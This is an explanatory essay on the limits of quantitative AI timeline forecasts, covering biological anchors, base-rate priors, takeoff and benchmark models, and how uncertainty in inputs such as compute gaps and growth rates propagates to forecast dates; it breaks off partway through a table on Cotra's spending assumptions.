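# Limits of quantitative AI forecasting models: how the quality of assumptions bounds the forecast

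## What a timeline model is, and what unaided judgement is

A timeline model is a calculation that turns assumptions about AI progress into a date, or a spread of dates, for some advanced form of AI. The debate centres on transformative AI (TAI), which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, defines as AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Most people who encountered this definition imagined a much smaller effect, so the organisation charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than those that came with the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

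Forecasters use two methods to predict when transformative AI will arrive. Some build an explicit model, writing down their assumptions and the rules for combining them, then computing the answer. Anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and compute again. Others rely on unaided judgement, which here means that a person or group weighs the considerations and names a date or a probability without computing it from a stated model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, made a similar distinction when it reviewed ten forecasts, five of each kind. The judgement-based forecasts included a survey of 738 machine-learning researchers, the pooled predictions of users of the forecasting site Metaculus, and the view of eight members of Samotsvety, a team with a strong record in forecasting contests.

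Someone who forecasts by unaided judgement may still have read every existing model, and Epoch AI notes that such forecasters may be using the models' dates as inputs. The reviewers classed Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) as an explicit model, but they classed the personal forecast she published two years later as judgement, although she had derived it from the same model. In practice, the two methods differ in how far a reader can trace the date back to the assumptions behind it.

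### The parts of a timeline model

A couple saving for a house deposit have £20,000, need £60,000 and put aside £10,000 a year, so they expect to be ready in four years. That answer depends on their current savings (£20,000), a threshold (£60,000) and a rate of growth (£10,000 a year). It also depends on a shape of growth, because they assume they will save the same amount every year rather than more as their pay rises. They know neither their future pay nor future house prices, so an honest answer would include a spread of uncertainty, perhaps three to six years.

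A typical timeline model has the same five parts. One of the simplest extrapolates the revenue of AI companies until it makes up most of the world economy. AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group, did this calculation in a post about its own, far more detailed model. Leading AI companies were then earning roughly $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that pace, revenue takes six years to grow 5,000-fold, to $100 trillion, which puts the date around the end of 2031. The group gives the method some weight but acknowledges its weaknesses. Nobody knows what revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, so the threshold is a guess. Every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off, which is a reason to doubt the assumed shape of the growth curve.

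Most models track something closer to capability than revenue is. Many use compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training an AI system, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Because the numbers are so large, modellers use orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so four orders of magnitude is a factor of 10,000. Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and algorithmic progress is the factor by which this requirement falls each year. Effective compute is the amount of compute in a training run multiplied by how efficiently current algorithms use it. If one operation with 2025 methods achieves as much as ten did with 2020 methods, a 2025 training run's effective compute is ten times its actual compute.

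Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, splits this quantity into three factors:

effective compute in the largest training run = quality of software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. A modeller can therefore forecast the growth rates of software, hardware and spending separately and add them to get how fast AI approaches the threshold.

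Other models track what AI systems can do. The most common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series of time horizon measurements. Modellers describe growth in the time horizon by its doubling time.

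If the doubling time stays constant, growth is exponential. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential. For example, if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes a tenth less, the second takes 5.4 months and the third just under 4.9. The six months is a parameter, a number the modeller enters. The choice between a constant and a shrinking doubling time is a structural assumption, a choice about how the parts of the model relate. AI Futures prefers the superexponential curve because it expects AI systems to eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, at which point the time horizon would be infinite. Users of its model can choose the exponential curve instead.

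The standard tool for handling uncertainty in a timeline model is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the model many times, each time with parameters drawn at random from ranges the modeller has set. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model shows what this adds. It estimates how long the world would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson estimated that this would require four orders of magnitude more effective compute, and that human investment alone would add half an order of magnitude a year on average, which gives eight years. A fuller simulation, in which AI also speeds up the research that improves it, gave five years. The Monte Carlo runs gave a median of about three years. Among runs that reached full automation by 2100, a tenth took 0.8 years or less to get there from the 20% level, and a tenth took 12.5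 years or more.

The simulation changed the central estimate as well as adding a range around it, partly because some combinations of inputs are impossible. If AGI needs little more compute than today's largest systems, the distance from 20% to 100% must also be small, and this constraint lowered the typical distance to about 3.3 orders of magnitude.

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its assumptions change, which shows which assumptions matter most. An all-things-considered forecast is a person's final forecast after adjusting the model's output for what the model leaves out. Davidson published his alongside the simulation. He kept the median at three years but raised the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 20, partly to allow for delays in training and deploying AI that the model omits.

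### The main families of model

Four families of timeline model are common, and they differ mostly in where the threshold comes from. Cotra based hers on biology, using the human brain to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative system, and then asked when a developer could afford that much. Her central date, around the 2050s, no longer seems plausible according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but later modellers have kept much of the design. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, both start from a similar compute threshold and add a feedback loop. As AI automates more work, the economy and AI research grow faster, and that growth pays for better AI, which automates more work.

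Base-rate models forecast from how often events of a certain kind happen (the base rate), rather than from when a growing quantity will cross a threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treated the history of AI as a run of failed attempts to build AGI. He started from Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century method for estimating how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. After N failures, the rule gives the next attempt at AGI a 1 in (N + 2) chance of success. With one attempt a year from 1956, the conventional start of the field, to 2020, that chance is 1 in 66. The rule also implies a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, which Davidson found far too high, so he replaced it with a family of rules in which the modeller chooses that first chance.

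Models in the benchmark family take their threshold from tests of AI systems. AI Futures has built two. The first accompanied AI 2027, a scenario the group published in April 2025, and the AI Futures Model replaced that first model in December 2025. Their main milestones differ, despite having similar names. The first model forecasts a superhuman coder, which has to match what a company trying to build AGI could do if all its coders were as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each. The AI Futures Model forecasts an Automated Coder, which can do all of such a company's coding work.

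| Family | Model | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute compared with the brain | Cotra's biological anchors | Six estimates of the training compute needed; algorithmic progress; the price of compute; willingness to spend | The probability, by year, that a developer can afford to train a transformative model |
| Base rates | Davidson's semi-informative priors | The year serious research began; what counts as one attempt; the chance of success on the first attempt; how fast failures lower that chance | The probability of AGI by a given year |
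| Automation feedback | Davidson's Full Takeoff Model | Compute needed for AGI; the distance from 20% to 100% of tasks; investment; returns to research | Years from 20% to 100% automation; a date for AGI; paths for software, hardware and GDP |
| Automation feedback | *GATE* | Compute needed for full automation; returns to research; costs of adding capital quickly; how well AI can stand in for human labour | Paths for automation, investment, output and consumption |
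| Extrapolated benchmarks | AI Futures' AI 2027 model | The time-horizon trend; the horizon a superhuman coder needs; the speed-up of research by AI | A spread of dates for the superhuman coder |
| Extrapolated benchmarks | AI Futures' AI Futures Model | The time-horizon trend; growth in compute and staff; the automation of coding and of research judgement | A spread of dates for the Automated Coder and later milestones |

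### Three ways to go wrong

A model can give a wrong date because a parameter is wrong, its structure is wrong, or it leaves out something that matters. The couple with the savings account might overestimate what they can put aside each year. They might assume they will save the same amount every year, when that amount will rise with their pay. Or they might forget that they will need to replace the car.

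AI Futures sorted its own revisions in enough detail to show all three, which modellers rarely do. With every parameter at its median, the December 2025 model put the arrival of the superhuman coder about five years later than the AI 2027 model had. New parameter estimates, most of them for the growth of the time horizon, account for about one of those years, and slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff accounts for about another. The old model also counted researchers' labour as an input to better software but left out the compute they need to run experiments, and correcting this added about one more year.

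The remaining two years came mainly from the model's structure. The old model did not properly account for diminishing returns, the tendency of research to get harder as the easy ideas run out. It implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. The modellers had not realised they were assuming this. They had also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the milestone, partly because of a programming bug.

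A wide spread of forecast dates does not cover every kind of error in a timeline model. A Monte Carlo simulation can cover an error in a parameter if the modeller set the range wide enough to include the true value. It covers an error in structure only if the modeller included the right structure among the alternatives, which is hard to do when the error comes from an assumption nobody has noticed. The simulation does not account for factors missing from the model.

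Missing factors are common, and modellers often know about them. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model leaves out training data, and *GATE* leaves out the availability and quality of data. The AI Futures Model assumes in effect that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and one of its modellers guesses that modelling data properly would push the dates back a little. Missing factors can also push a forecast in different directions. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a summary of Cotra's report, Cotra thought her model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, because unforeseen obstacles such as regulation might get in the way, and understated it in the long term, because researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

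### Dates for different milestones

Two forecasts can name the same year and still disagree, because forecasters predict different milestones. Cotra's milestone is a single trained model, many copies of which would together have at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, though she forecast only when the compute to train it would become affordable. In 2021 Davidson forecast programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. By 2023 he was comparing AI with a human professional and asking when it could "readily" do the work, meaning that organisations could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year if they gave it priority. Samotsvety's eight forecasters used a conversational test in which the machine must match a top-5% human who can consult experts. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, although it summarises Cotra's report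 for lay readers, concentrates on AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

Transformative AI is also not a precisely defined event to forecast. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compares four existing definitions and finds all of them somewhat ambiguous. For example, it is unclear what would count as a radical change in welfare, wealth or power.

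A forecast can depend heavily on how its milestone is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI academics that AI Futures cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by beliefs about technology alone. A single forecaster can also change the milestone between forecasts. When Cotra moved her dates earlier in her personal forecast, one of the reasons Epoch AI lists is that she had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative. That part of the change reflects an easier milestone rather than a new view of the pace of progress.

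## How an error in an input becomes an error in the date

Once forecasters have agreed on a milestone, the simplest way to date it takes two numbers: how far AI is from the threshold, and how fast it is getting closer. The couple saving for a house did the same sum when they divided the £40,000 they lacked by £10,000 a year. Effective compute multiplies each year instead of growing by a fixed amount, so modellers measure both numbers in orders of magnitude:

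years to arrival = gap in orders of magnitude ÷ growth in orders of magnitude per year

Tenfold growth a year is one order of magnitude a year. Threefold growth is 0.477, the base-10 logarithm of 3. Suppose the milestone needs a trillion times more effective compute than today's largest training run, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. At tenfold growth the wait is 12.0 years, and at threefold growth it is 25.2 years. (Twelve is a round number for illustration, not an estimate.)

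### Errors in the threshold and errors in growth

If the modeller set the threshold ten times too low, the true gap is 13 orders of magnitude, and the milestone arrives 1.0 year later than forecast at tenfold growth or 2.1 years later at threefold growth. At a given growth rate, each factor of ten in the threshold moves the date by the same number of years, whether the original gap was 5 or 12 orders of magnitude. When growth is fast, even a large error in the threshold has a small effect on the date. At tenfold growth, an error of a factor of a thousand moves it by only three years.

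An error in the growth rate changes the wait by the same percentage whether a milestone is near or distant, so it moves the distant date by more years. If the couple can save only £8,000 a year, a fifth less than they assumed, they will wait 5 years instead of 4, which is a quarter longer. Similarly, if growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude a year, is a fifth lower than assumed, a 4-year wait becomes 5 years and a 20-year wait becomes 25.

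Overestimating growth also shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the gap is 12 orders of magnitude and assumed growth is one order of magnitude a year, the forecast is 12 years. If growth is actually 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is 24 years, or 12 years longer. If it is 1.5, the wait is 8 years, or only 4 years shorter.

Growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, is the sum of growth in software, hardware and spending, so an error in any one of them changes the total by the same amount. Suppose each contributes 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, for a total of 0.75. Growing by 12 orders of magnitude then takes 16 years. If software actually contributes 0.5 a year, the total is 1.0 and the wait falls to 12 years. Cotra's biological anchors report contained an error of this kind in its rate of algorithmic progress.

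### Combining two uncertain inputs

A modeller does not know the errors in advance but can estimate how uncertain each input is. For example, the gap might be 12 ± 2 orders of magnitude and growth 0.75 ± 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. The figure after each ± is one standard deviation, and roughly two-thirds of the plausible values lie within that distance of the central value. The example also assumes that the two errors are independent, meaning that knowing one would not help to predict the other.

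The central forecast is 12 ÷ 0.75, or 16 years. When one uncertain number is divided by another, the squares of their percentage errors add, at least approximately:

(error in wait ÷ wait)² = (error in gap ÷ gap)² + (error in growth ÷ growth)²

The gap is uncertain by 17% and growth by 27%. Their squares are 0.028 and 0.071, which add up to 0.099. The square root of that is 0.31, and 31% of 16 years is 5.0 years, so the forecast is 16 ± 5.0 years.

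The square of a standard deviation is the variance, which is useful here because the variances from independent errors add up. Growth supplies 0.071 of the total 0.099, or about 72% of the variance in the date. The modeller can use this to work out which research would sharpen the forecast most:

| What the modeller learns | Remaining error in the date |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | ± 5.0 years |
| Enough to halve the error in the gap | ± 4.5 years |
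| The exact gap | ± 4.3 years |
| Enough to halve the error in growth | ± 3.4 years |
| The exact growth rate | ± 2.7 years |

Learning the exact gap would narrow the forecast by about nine months, but it would require settling how much compute the milestone takes, which is among the hardest questions in the field. Halving the error in growth would narrow the forecast by more than a year and a half.

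These figures come from an approximation that works best when the errors are small and that gives early and late arrival the same margin of error. With the gap at 12, the wait is 21.8 years if growth is one standard deviation below the centre and 12.6 years if it is one standard deviation above. The range extends further on the late side, which is one reason to run a Monte Carlo simulation and report percentiles instead of a single ± figure.

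### The exact limit on precision

As the table illustrates, knowing the other inputs more precisely cannot remove the uncertainty in the date that comes from the worst-known influential input. If a modeller learned the exact value of every input except one, the variance left in the date would, on average, be the variance that the unknown input causes by itself when the others are held at their true values.

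The words "on average" matter because the remaining error depends on the size of the gap the modeller finds. If the gap is 10 orders of magnitude, the uncertainty in growth leaves an error of about 3.6 years. If the gap is 14 orders of magnitude, the error is about 5.0 years, and the forecast is as wide as it was before the modeller learned the gap.

A poorly known input severely limits the forecast's accuracy only if it is also influential, meaning that changing it moves the date a long way.

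This limit applies to how uncertain a forecaster should be, not to how wrong the forecast will prove to be, because two errors can cancel. If the true gap is 9 instead of 12 and true growth is 0.5625 instead of 0.75, both inputs were a third too high, but the milestone still arrives in 16 years. Forecasters can't count on this in advance, and because it can happen, a correct date is weak evidence that the inputs were right.

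Errors can also add up when they share a cause. A modeller who underrates AI researchers may assume both that the milestone needs more compute than it does and that algorithms improve more slowly than they do, and both mistakes push the date later. If the errors in gap and growth have a correlation of −0.5, so that overestimates of one tend to accompany underestimates of the other, the uncertainty rises from 5.0 years to 6.1. With a correlation of +0.5, the errors partly offset each other and the uncertainty falls to 3.7 years.

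Modellers often assume that inputs are independent because it is convenient. Epoch AI notes an example in a model of whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer. The model independently draws dates for when hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience will be sufficient, and takes the latest as the date of emulation. But rapid progress in scanning would probably speed up neuroscience. Assuming independence tends to push the forecast later, because at least one of the four dates is more likely to be very late when they are unrelated.

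A sound structure also contributes information, so a forecast can be more useful than its worst input would suggest. If the gap is uncertain by ± 2 orders of magnitude, the milestone might need anywhere from ten billion to a hundred trillion times today's effective compute. At a growth rate of 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, the wait is between 13.3 and 18.7 years. Because compute grows exponentially, a ten-thousand-fold range in the requirement becomes a range of about five years in the date.

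That gain depends on the model's structure being right. The ± 5.0 years does not account for a change in the growth rate, or for the chance that the whole model is wrong. The gain also depends on input ranges that match the evidence. If the modeller writes growth as 0.75 ± 0.05 when the evidence supports only ± 0.2, the calculation gives 16 ± 2.9 years, but the real uncertainty is still ± 5.0 years.

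### A base-rate model with one dominant input

Base-rate models have neither a gap nor a growth rate, but a single poorly known input can dominate them as well. In his 2021 model of semi-informative priors, Davidson needed a figure for how likely AGI would have seemed in the first year of serious research. Call it p. After N years of failure, his standard rule gives:

chance of AGI in the next year = 1 ÷ (1/p + N)

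Laplace's rule of succession is the special case in which p is one half. If p is 1/300 and research has failed for 64 years, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 364.

To find the chance over several years, multiply the chances of failure and subtract the result from one. The chance of failing next year is 363/364, the year after it is 364/365, and so on. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, so after 16 years the product is simply 363/379. The chance of success by 2036, counting from 2020, is the remaining 16/379, or 4.2%. The same cancellation works for any p, and it also shows when the cumulative chance reaches 50%:

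| Assumed first-year chance (p) | Chance next year, after 64 failures | Chance within 16 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 66 | 20% | 65 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 164 | 8.9% | 163 |
| 1/300 | 1 in 364 | 4.2% | 363 |
| 1/1000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% | 1,063 |

Davidson considered values of p from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. Across that range, the 16-year forecast varies by a factor of six and the median wait by 900 years.

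The number of failures is known almost perfectly, but it does little to correct a bad choice of p. The 64 failures cut the yearly chance from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66 if p is 1/2, but only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,064 if p is 1/1,000, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries would not be surprised by 64 years of failure. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against building it soon. A forecast below about 5% by 2036 would have to rest mainly on a belief, held before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

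Davidson estimated p by comparing AGI with several classes of past achievement. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median completion time of 75 years. After adjusting for the failures that such a list omits, he got a conservative p of 1/300, against an optimistic 1/50. Notable mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170. They had the best data, but Davidson thought they were the least informative comparison because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. He called all of these arguments fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more in either direction.

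Davidson's choice of what to count as one attempt mattered almost as much. In the table above, each calendar year is one attempt. He also tried counting attempts by the growth in total research effort and by the growth in compute used for the largest AI systems. Both were rising quickly, which put many more attempts between 2020 and 2036. His central estimate was 4% with calendar years, 8% with research effort and 15% with compute. After weighting the versions, he settled on about 8% and considered anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

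A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explainer of the model, objected that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could sensibly estimate, and called the approach useless. The objection is reasonable when applied to Laplace's rule, which implies a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research if each year counts as a trial, but 99% if each month does, even though nothing about AI has changed.

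Davidson addressed this by choosing p to give a believable chance over a longer period, such as 10% in the first 20 years. Switching from years to months then means more attempts but a lower chance per attempt, so the forecast barely moves. He also compared his rule with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. The two gave very different forecasts for the early years of research, but after a few decades their yearly chances were within a factor of two of each other. Choosing p this way deals with the arbitrary length of an attempt, but it provides no better evidence for the believable chance, which is still a judgement about how hard AGI is.

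### Finding the inputs that matter

When a model has two inputs, a modeller can work out by hand which one affects the output more. Larger models need a sensitivity analysis, which usually varies one input at a time. The modeller sets every input to a baseline value, moves one across its plausible range while holding the others fixed, records how much the output changes, and repeats this for each input.

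Davidson did this for his base-rate model, starting from Laplace's rule:

| Input | Values he tried | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| When serious research began | From the Industrial Revolution to 2000 | 7% to 43% |
| What counts as one attempt | A calendar year; a researcher-year; a 1% rise in total researcher-years | 14% to 71% |
| How fast failures lower the chance | Two settings | 11% to 20% |
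| First-year chance (p) | 1/2 down to 1/10,000 | 0.1% to 20% |

The definition of an attempt changed the forecast most in percentage points, but p changed it most in proportion, by a factor of 200. The ranking of inputs therefore depends partly on how the modeller measures a change in the forecast. Davidson treated p as the most important input because its uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude and it alone could make the forecast very low.

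The effect of an input error also depends on the baseline. Davidson warned readers not to trust the numbers in this exercise, because they rest on Laplace's first-year chance (p) of one half. When he repeated part of it with better values of p, the other inputs mattered much less. Under Laplace's rule, moving the start of serious research from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 43%. With p at 1/300, the same move raises it only from 4.2% to 4.8%. An analyst who stopped after the first exercise would have put a lot of work into the history of AI, which has little effect on the forecast when p is this low.

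The start date and p interact, meaning the effect of each depends on the value of the other. The gap and the growth rate also interact. Widening the gap by an order of magnitude adds 2.1 years at threefold annual growth and 1.0 year at tenfold. An analyst who varies one input at a time cannot detect these interactions.

In global sensitivity analysis, the analyst draws all the inputs at random from their ranges, runs the model thousands of times, and divides the variance of the output among the inputs and their interactions. *Models with higher effective dimensions tend to produce more uncertain estimates* (Puy, Beneventano and colleagues, 2022) sets out the standard measures, which co-author Andrea Saltelli helped to develop.

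An input's first-order effect is the share of the variance in the forecast date that it causes alone, which equals the average share that would disappear if the modeller learned that input's exact value. The total-order effect also includes the input's interactions with other inputs. If the inputs are independent, it equals the average share that would remain if the modeller learned the exact values of all the others. The total-order effect therefore measures the limit described earlier exactly, even in complicated models where the simple formula for combining errors fails.

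In the example of 12 ± 2 and 0.75 ± 0.2, the interaction between the two inputs accounts for about 2% of the variance if growth follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative. Most of the variance comes from growth alone. Interactions can be much larger in a model with feedback.

### Sensitivity in Davidson's takeoff model

In the Full Takeoff Model from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the time from 20% to 100% automation depends on the size of a compute gap and the speed of crossing it, which rises as AI takes over more of the work. Before allowing for bottlenecks, Davidson estimated that AI would contribute more to software and hardware progress than rising human investment would once it had automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. For spending on compute, the figure was about 45%. A modeller who divided the whole gap by today's growth rate would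 therefore overestimate the time, and an error in the gap would also change how much acceleration takes place before full automation.

An error in one input can shift two forecasts in opposite directions. If the compute needed for AGI is held fixed, widening the gap between 20% and 100% automation makes the transition take longer. But AGI itself arrives sooner, because AI that can do 20% of tasks appears earlier and has more time to speed up research. Any claim about the model's sensitivity to the gap therefore needs to specify the output.

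Some of the model's responses to changed inputs are harder to defend. Raising the compute required for full automation, while holding the requirement for 20% automation fixed, can make 6% automation arrive earlier, which is odd because a harder final task should not make the early tasks easier. This appears to happen because of how the model spreads compute requirements across tasks, so a sensitivity test can expose a questionable structural assumption as well as an important input.

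Epoch AI, which programmed the model and ran its simulations, analyzed how important each parameter is in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Some parameters matter far more than others. The most influential ones, both for the date of AGI and for the speed of the transition, correspond to the five main controls on the website it introduces, where users can change the inputs. Epoch AI described the analysis as superficial, so the ranking is a guide to which inputs to check first, not a full breakdown of the variance.

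A separate comparison shows the effect of changing one input, the compute needed for AGI. Epoch AI ran the Monte Carlo simulation, with 10,000 samples, around two estimates of this input. Davidson reported how often each version produced a slow takeoff, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines as the world economy completing a four-year doubling before it first doubles in a single year. This happened in 74% of runs with a median requirement of about 10³⁶ FLOP and 49% of runs with a median of about 10³¹ FLOP.

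Both versions already drew the requirement from a wide range, but the forecast still depended on where Davidson centred that range, and moving the centre changed a likely outcome to one with roughly even odds. The version centred on 10³⁶ had a median date for AGI of 2043, with a tenth of runs reaching it by about 2029 and at least a tenth not reaching it before 2100.

### When more detail helps

A natural way to try to narrow an uncertain model's answer is to make the model more realistic. Puy and colleagues examined whether this works for models with no outcome data to check against, such as forecasts of a new epidemic or of the effects of a new technology. Timeline models also lack outcome data, because nobody has yet observed the arrival of transformative AI.

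One study described each model by two properties: how many inputs noticeably affect the output, and how many must interact at once to explain almost all of the output's variance. It generated more than two million artificial models by randomly combining 13 kinds of mathematical relationship. Models with a larger number of influential inputs and more complex interactions tended to give more uncertain outputs. Adding interactions widened the spread of outputs even when the number of inputs stayed the same.

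Extra inputs tended to widen the spread of a model's results. However, models with different numbers of influential inputs sometimes had the same spread, and extra inputs that interacted little with others did not necessarily widen it. The effect also varied among the real models that Puy and colleagues examined. Adding vaccination to a simple model of COVID-19 left its spread almost unchanged, but an extended version with different vaccination strategies gave much less certain results for later stages of the epidemic.

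In a model of leaking nuclear waste, uncertainty grew at every stage as the radioactive material moved from its container through a surrounding buffer, into the rock, and then into drinking water. It grew most when the material entered the rock. Puy and colleagues therefore argued that regulators should limit the radioactivity leaving the buffer instead of the dose people eventually receive, which the model cannot predict well. A timeline forecaster could similarly forecast when developers will reach a certain level of compute, and estimate the economic effects separately, with less certainty.

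However, extra detail can widen the spread without making the forecast worse. Puy and colleagues also studied a calculation of how much water farmers need for irrigation, which depends on the rate at which water leaves the soil and a reference crop. Scientists have about 50 equations for this rate, and the results of two popular ones can differ by a factor of two or more. When the researchers let the computer choose between those two at random, the spread became much larger than with either equation alone. That uncertainty already existed, but a modeller who picked one equation left it out.

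*How a quest for mathematical truth and complex models can lead to useless scientific predictions*, a plain-language account of this research in The Conversation, puts the burden of proof on modellers who claim that added detail makes estimates more accurate. That is fair, and the date formula shows how they could meet it.

Splitting a badly known input into parts helps only if someone can measure the parts well enough to reduce the total error. Suppose the modeller who estimated growth at 0.75 ± 0.2 now estimates software, hardware and spending separately, and has good enough data to estimate each to within ± 0.05. If those errors are independent, the uncertainty in total growth is ± 0.09, and the error in the date falls from 5.0 years to 3.2. If the data is poor and each component is uncertain by ± 0.15, the error in the date rises to 6.2 years. In that case, either the original ± 0.2 was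 too confident, or the errors in the components offset one another and the modeller should not treat them as independent.

Detail also helps when it corrects a bias, even if it widens the spread. Suppose the simple model ignores a delay for building data centres, and the modeller's best estimate of that delay is 2 ± 2 years. Adding it changes the forecast from 16 ± 5.0 years to 18 ± 5.4. The new forecast is less precise, but its central estimate is better and its range includes the uncertainty about the delay. AI Futures made this sort of correction when it added the compute that researchers need for experiments to its model.

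Models can be useful for more than the number they produce. Puy and colleagues accept that complexity is worthwhile when the aim is to explore what a set of assumptions implies, because a detailed model may reveal behaviour that nobody expected. Davidson's feedback model is valuable in this way because it shows that a longer transition and an earlier AGI can go together, which the simple formula cannot represent. But detailed models are harder to check. Puy and colleagues note that a model that takes days to run once cannot be run thousands of times to map its uncertainty, and suggest that detailed models may seem more accurate partly because they are difficult to test.

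Automating one task often makes neighbouring tasks easier to automate, for example by standardising the work around them, but Davidson's model leaves this out. He agreed with this criticism and sketched how a better version could lower the compute requirement for further tasks over time. But he left the model as it was, because his estimates of those requirements were already so rough that he did not think the omission added much to the uncertainty.

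## One growth rate set too low: the biological anchors report

Cotra worked on her report about biological anchors between May 2019 and July 2020, as a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy. The largest error found since is in her forecast of when a developer could afford enough compute for a transformative model. Her estimates of how much compute that model would need with 2020 methods also look strange, and many critics attacked them.

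### Six estimates of the compute required

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing it. She set out six defensible answers, which she called biological anchors. She gave each a probability distribution, then weighted the distributions and combined them.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs as a person grows up. Cotra's central estimate is that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP over 32 years, or about a billion seconds. She thought this far too low, partly because engineered things are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and raised the estimate by three orders of magnitude.

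The evolution anchor counts the computation in every animal nervous system from the first neurons to modern humans, a period of roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She took a nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical ancestor. With 10²¹ nematodes alive at any time, each performing 10,000 FLOP a second, the total over that period is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three more anchors assume a neural network of the kind in use in 2020, scaled up until it does about as much computation per second as a brain. Cotra allowed it ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP, because she judged human designs to be less efficient. Such a network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable values, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The compute needed to train it is then:

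training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. The middle term, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. That might be about a word for writing grammatical English, or months or years for learning a new skill as people do. With one data point per adjustable value, a horizon of 30 subjective seconds gives 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² FLOP. A horizon a thousand times longer needs a thousand times the compute. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty, so she divided the range into short, medium and long horizons.

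The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but gives the model only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes. It also assumes a long horizon, since evolution gets its feedback once a generation. Epoch AI's summary gives the medians and weights:

| Anchor | Basis | Median compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, up to 1,000 subjective seconds per data point | 10³² | 15% |
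| Genome | Brain-speed model with as many values as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

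Cotra also used the market as evidence. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, had taken about 10²³ FLOP and roughly $1 million to train. She reasoned that if a transformative model needed no more than that, some company would probably have trained one already. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's compute and gave less weight to values up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and had little effect on the other anchors.

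The weights were her judgement, and for some of them she said how far a reasonable person could differ. She gave an 80% chance that the compute estimated by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, but could see someone putting that chance at one in three. She put 10% on "none of these" and thought 25% defensible. The weights, added up from the anchor that requires the least compute, reach 50% in the medium-horizon row, so 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is a fair single number for what she thought the milestone required.

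### When a developer could afford it

Cotra expected spending on training runs to shoot up until 2025 and rise more slowly afterwards, so her long-run forecast starts in that year. She assumed that the largest run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶. From there, three trends closed the gap:

| Input | Forecast from 2025 | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Limit |
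|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | Doubles every 2 years | 1.41-fold | 0.15 | 1% of the GDP of the largest economy |
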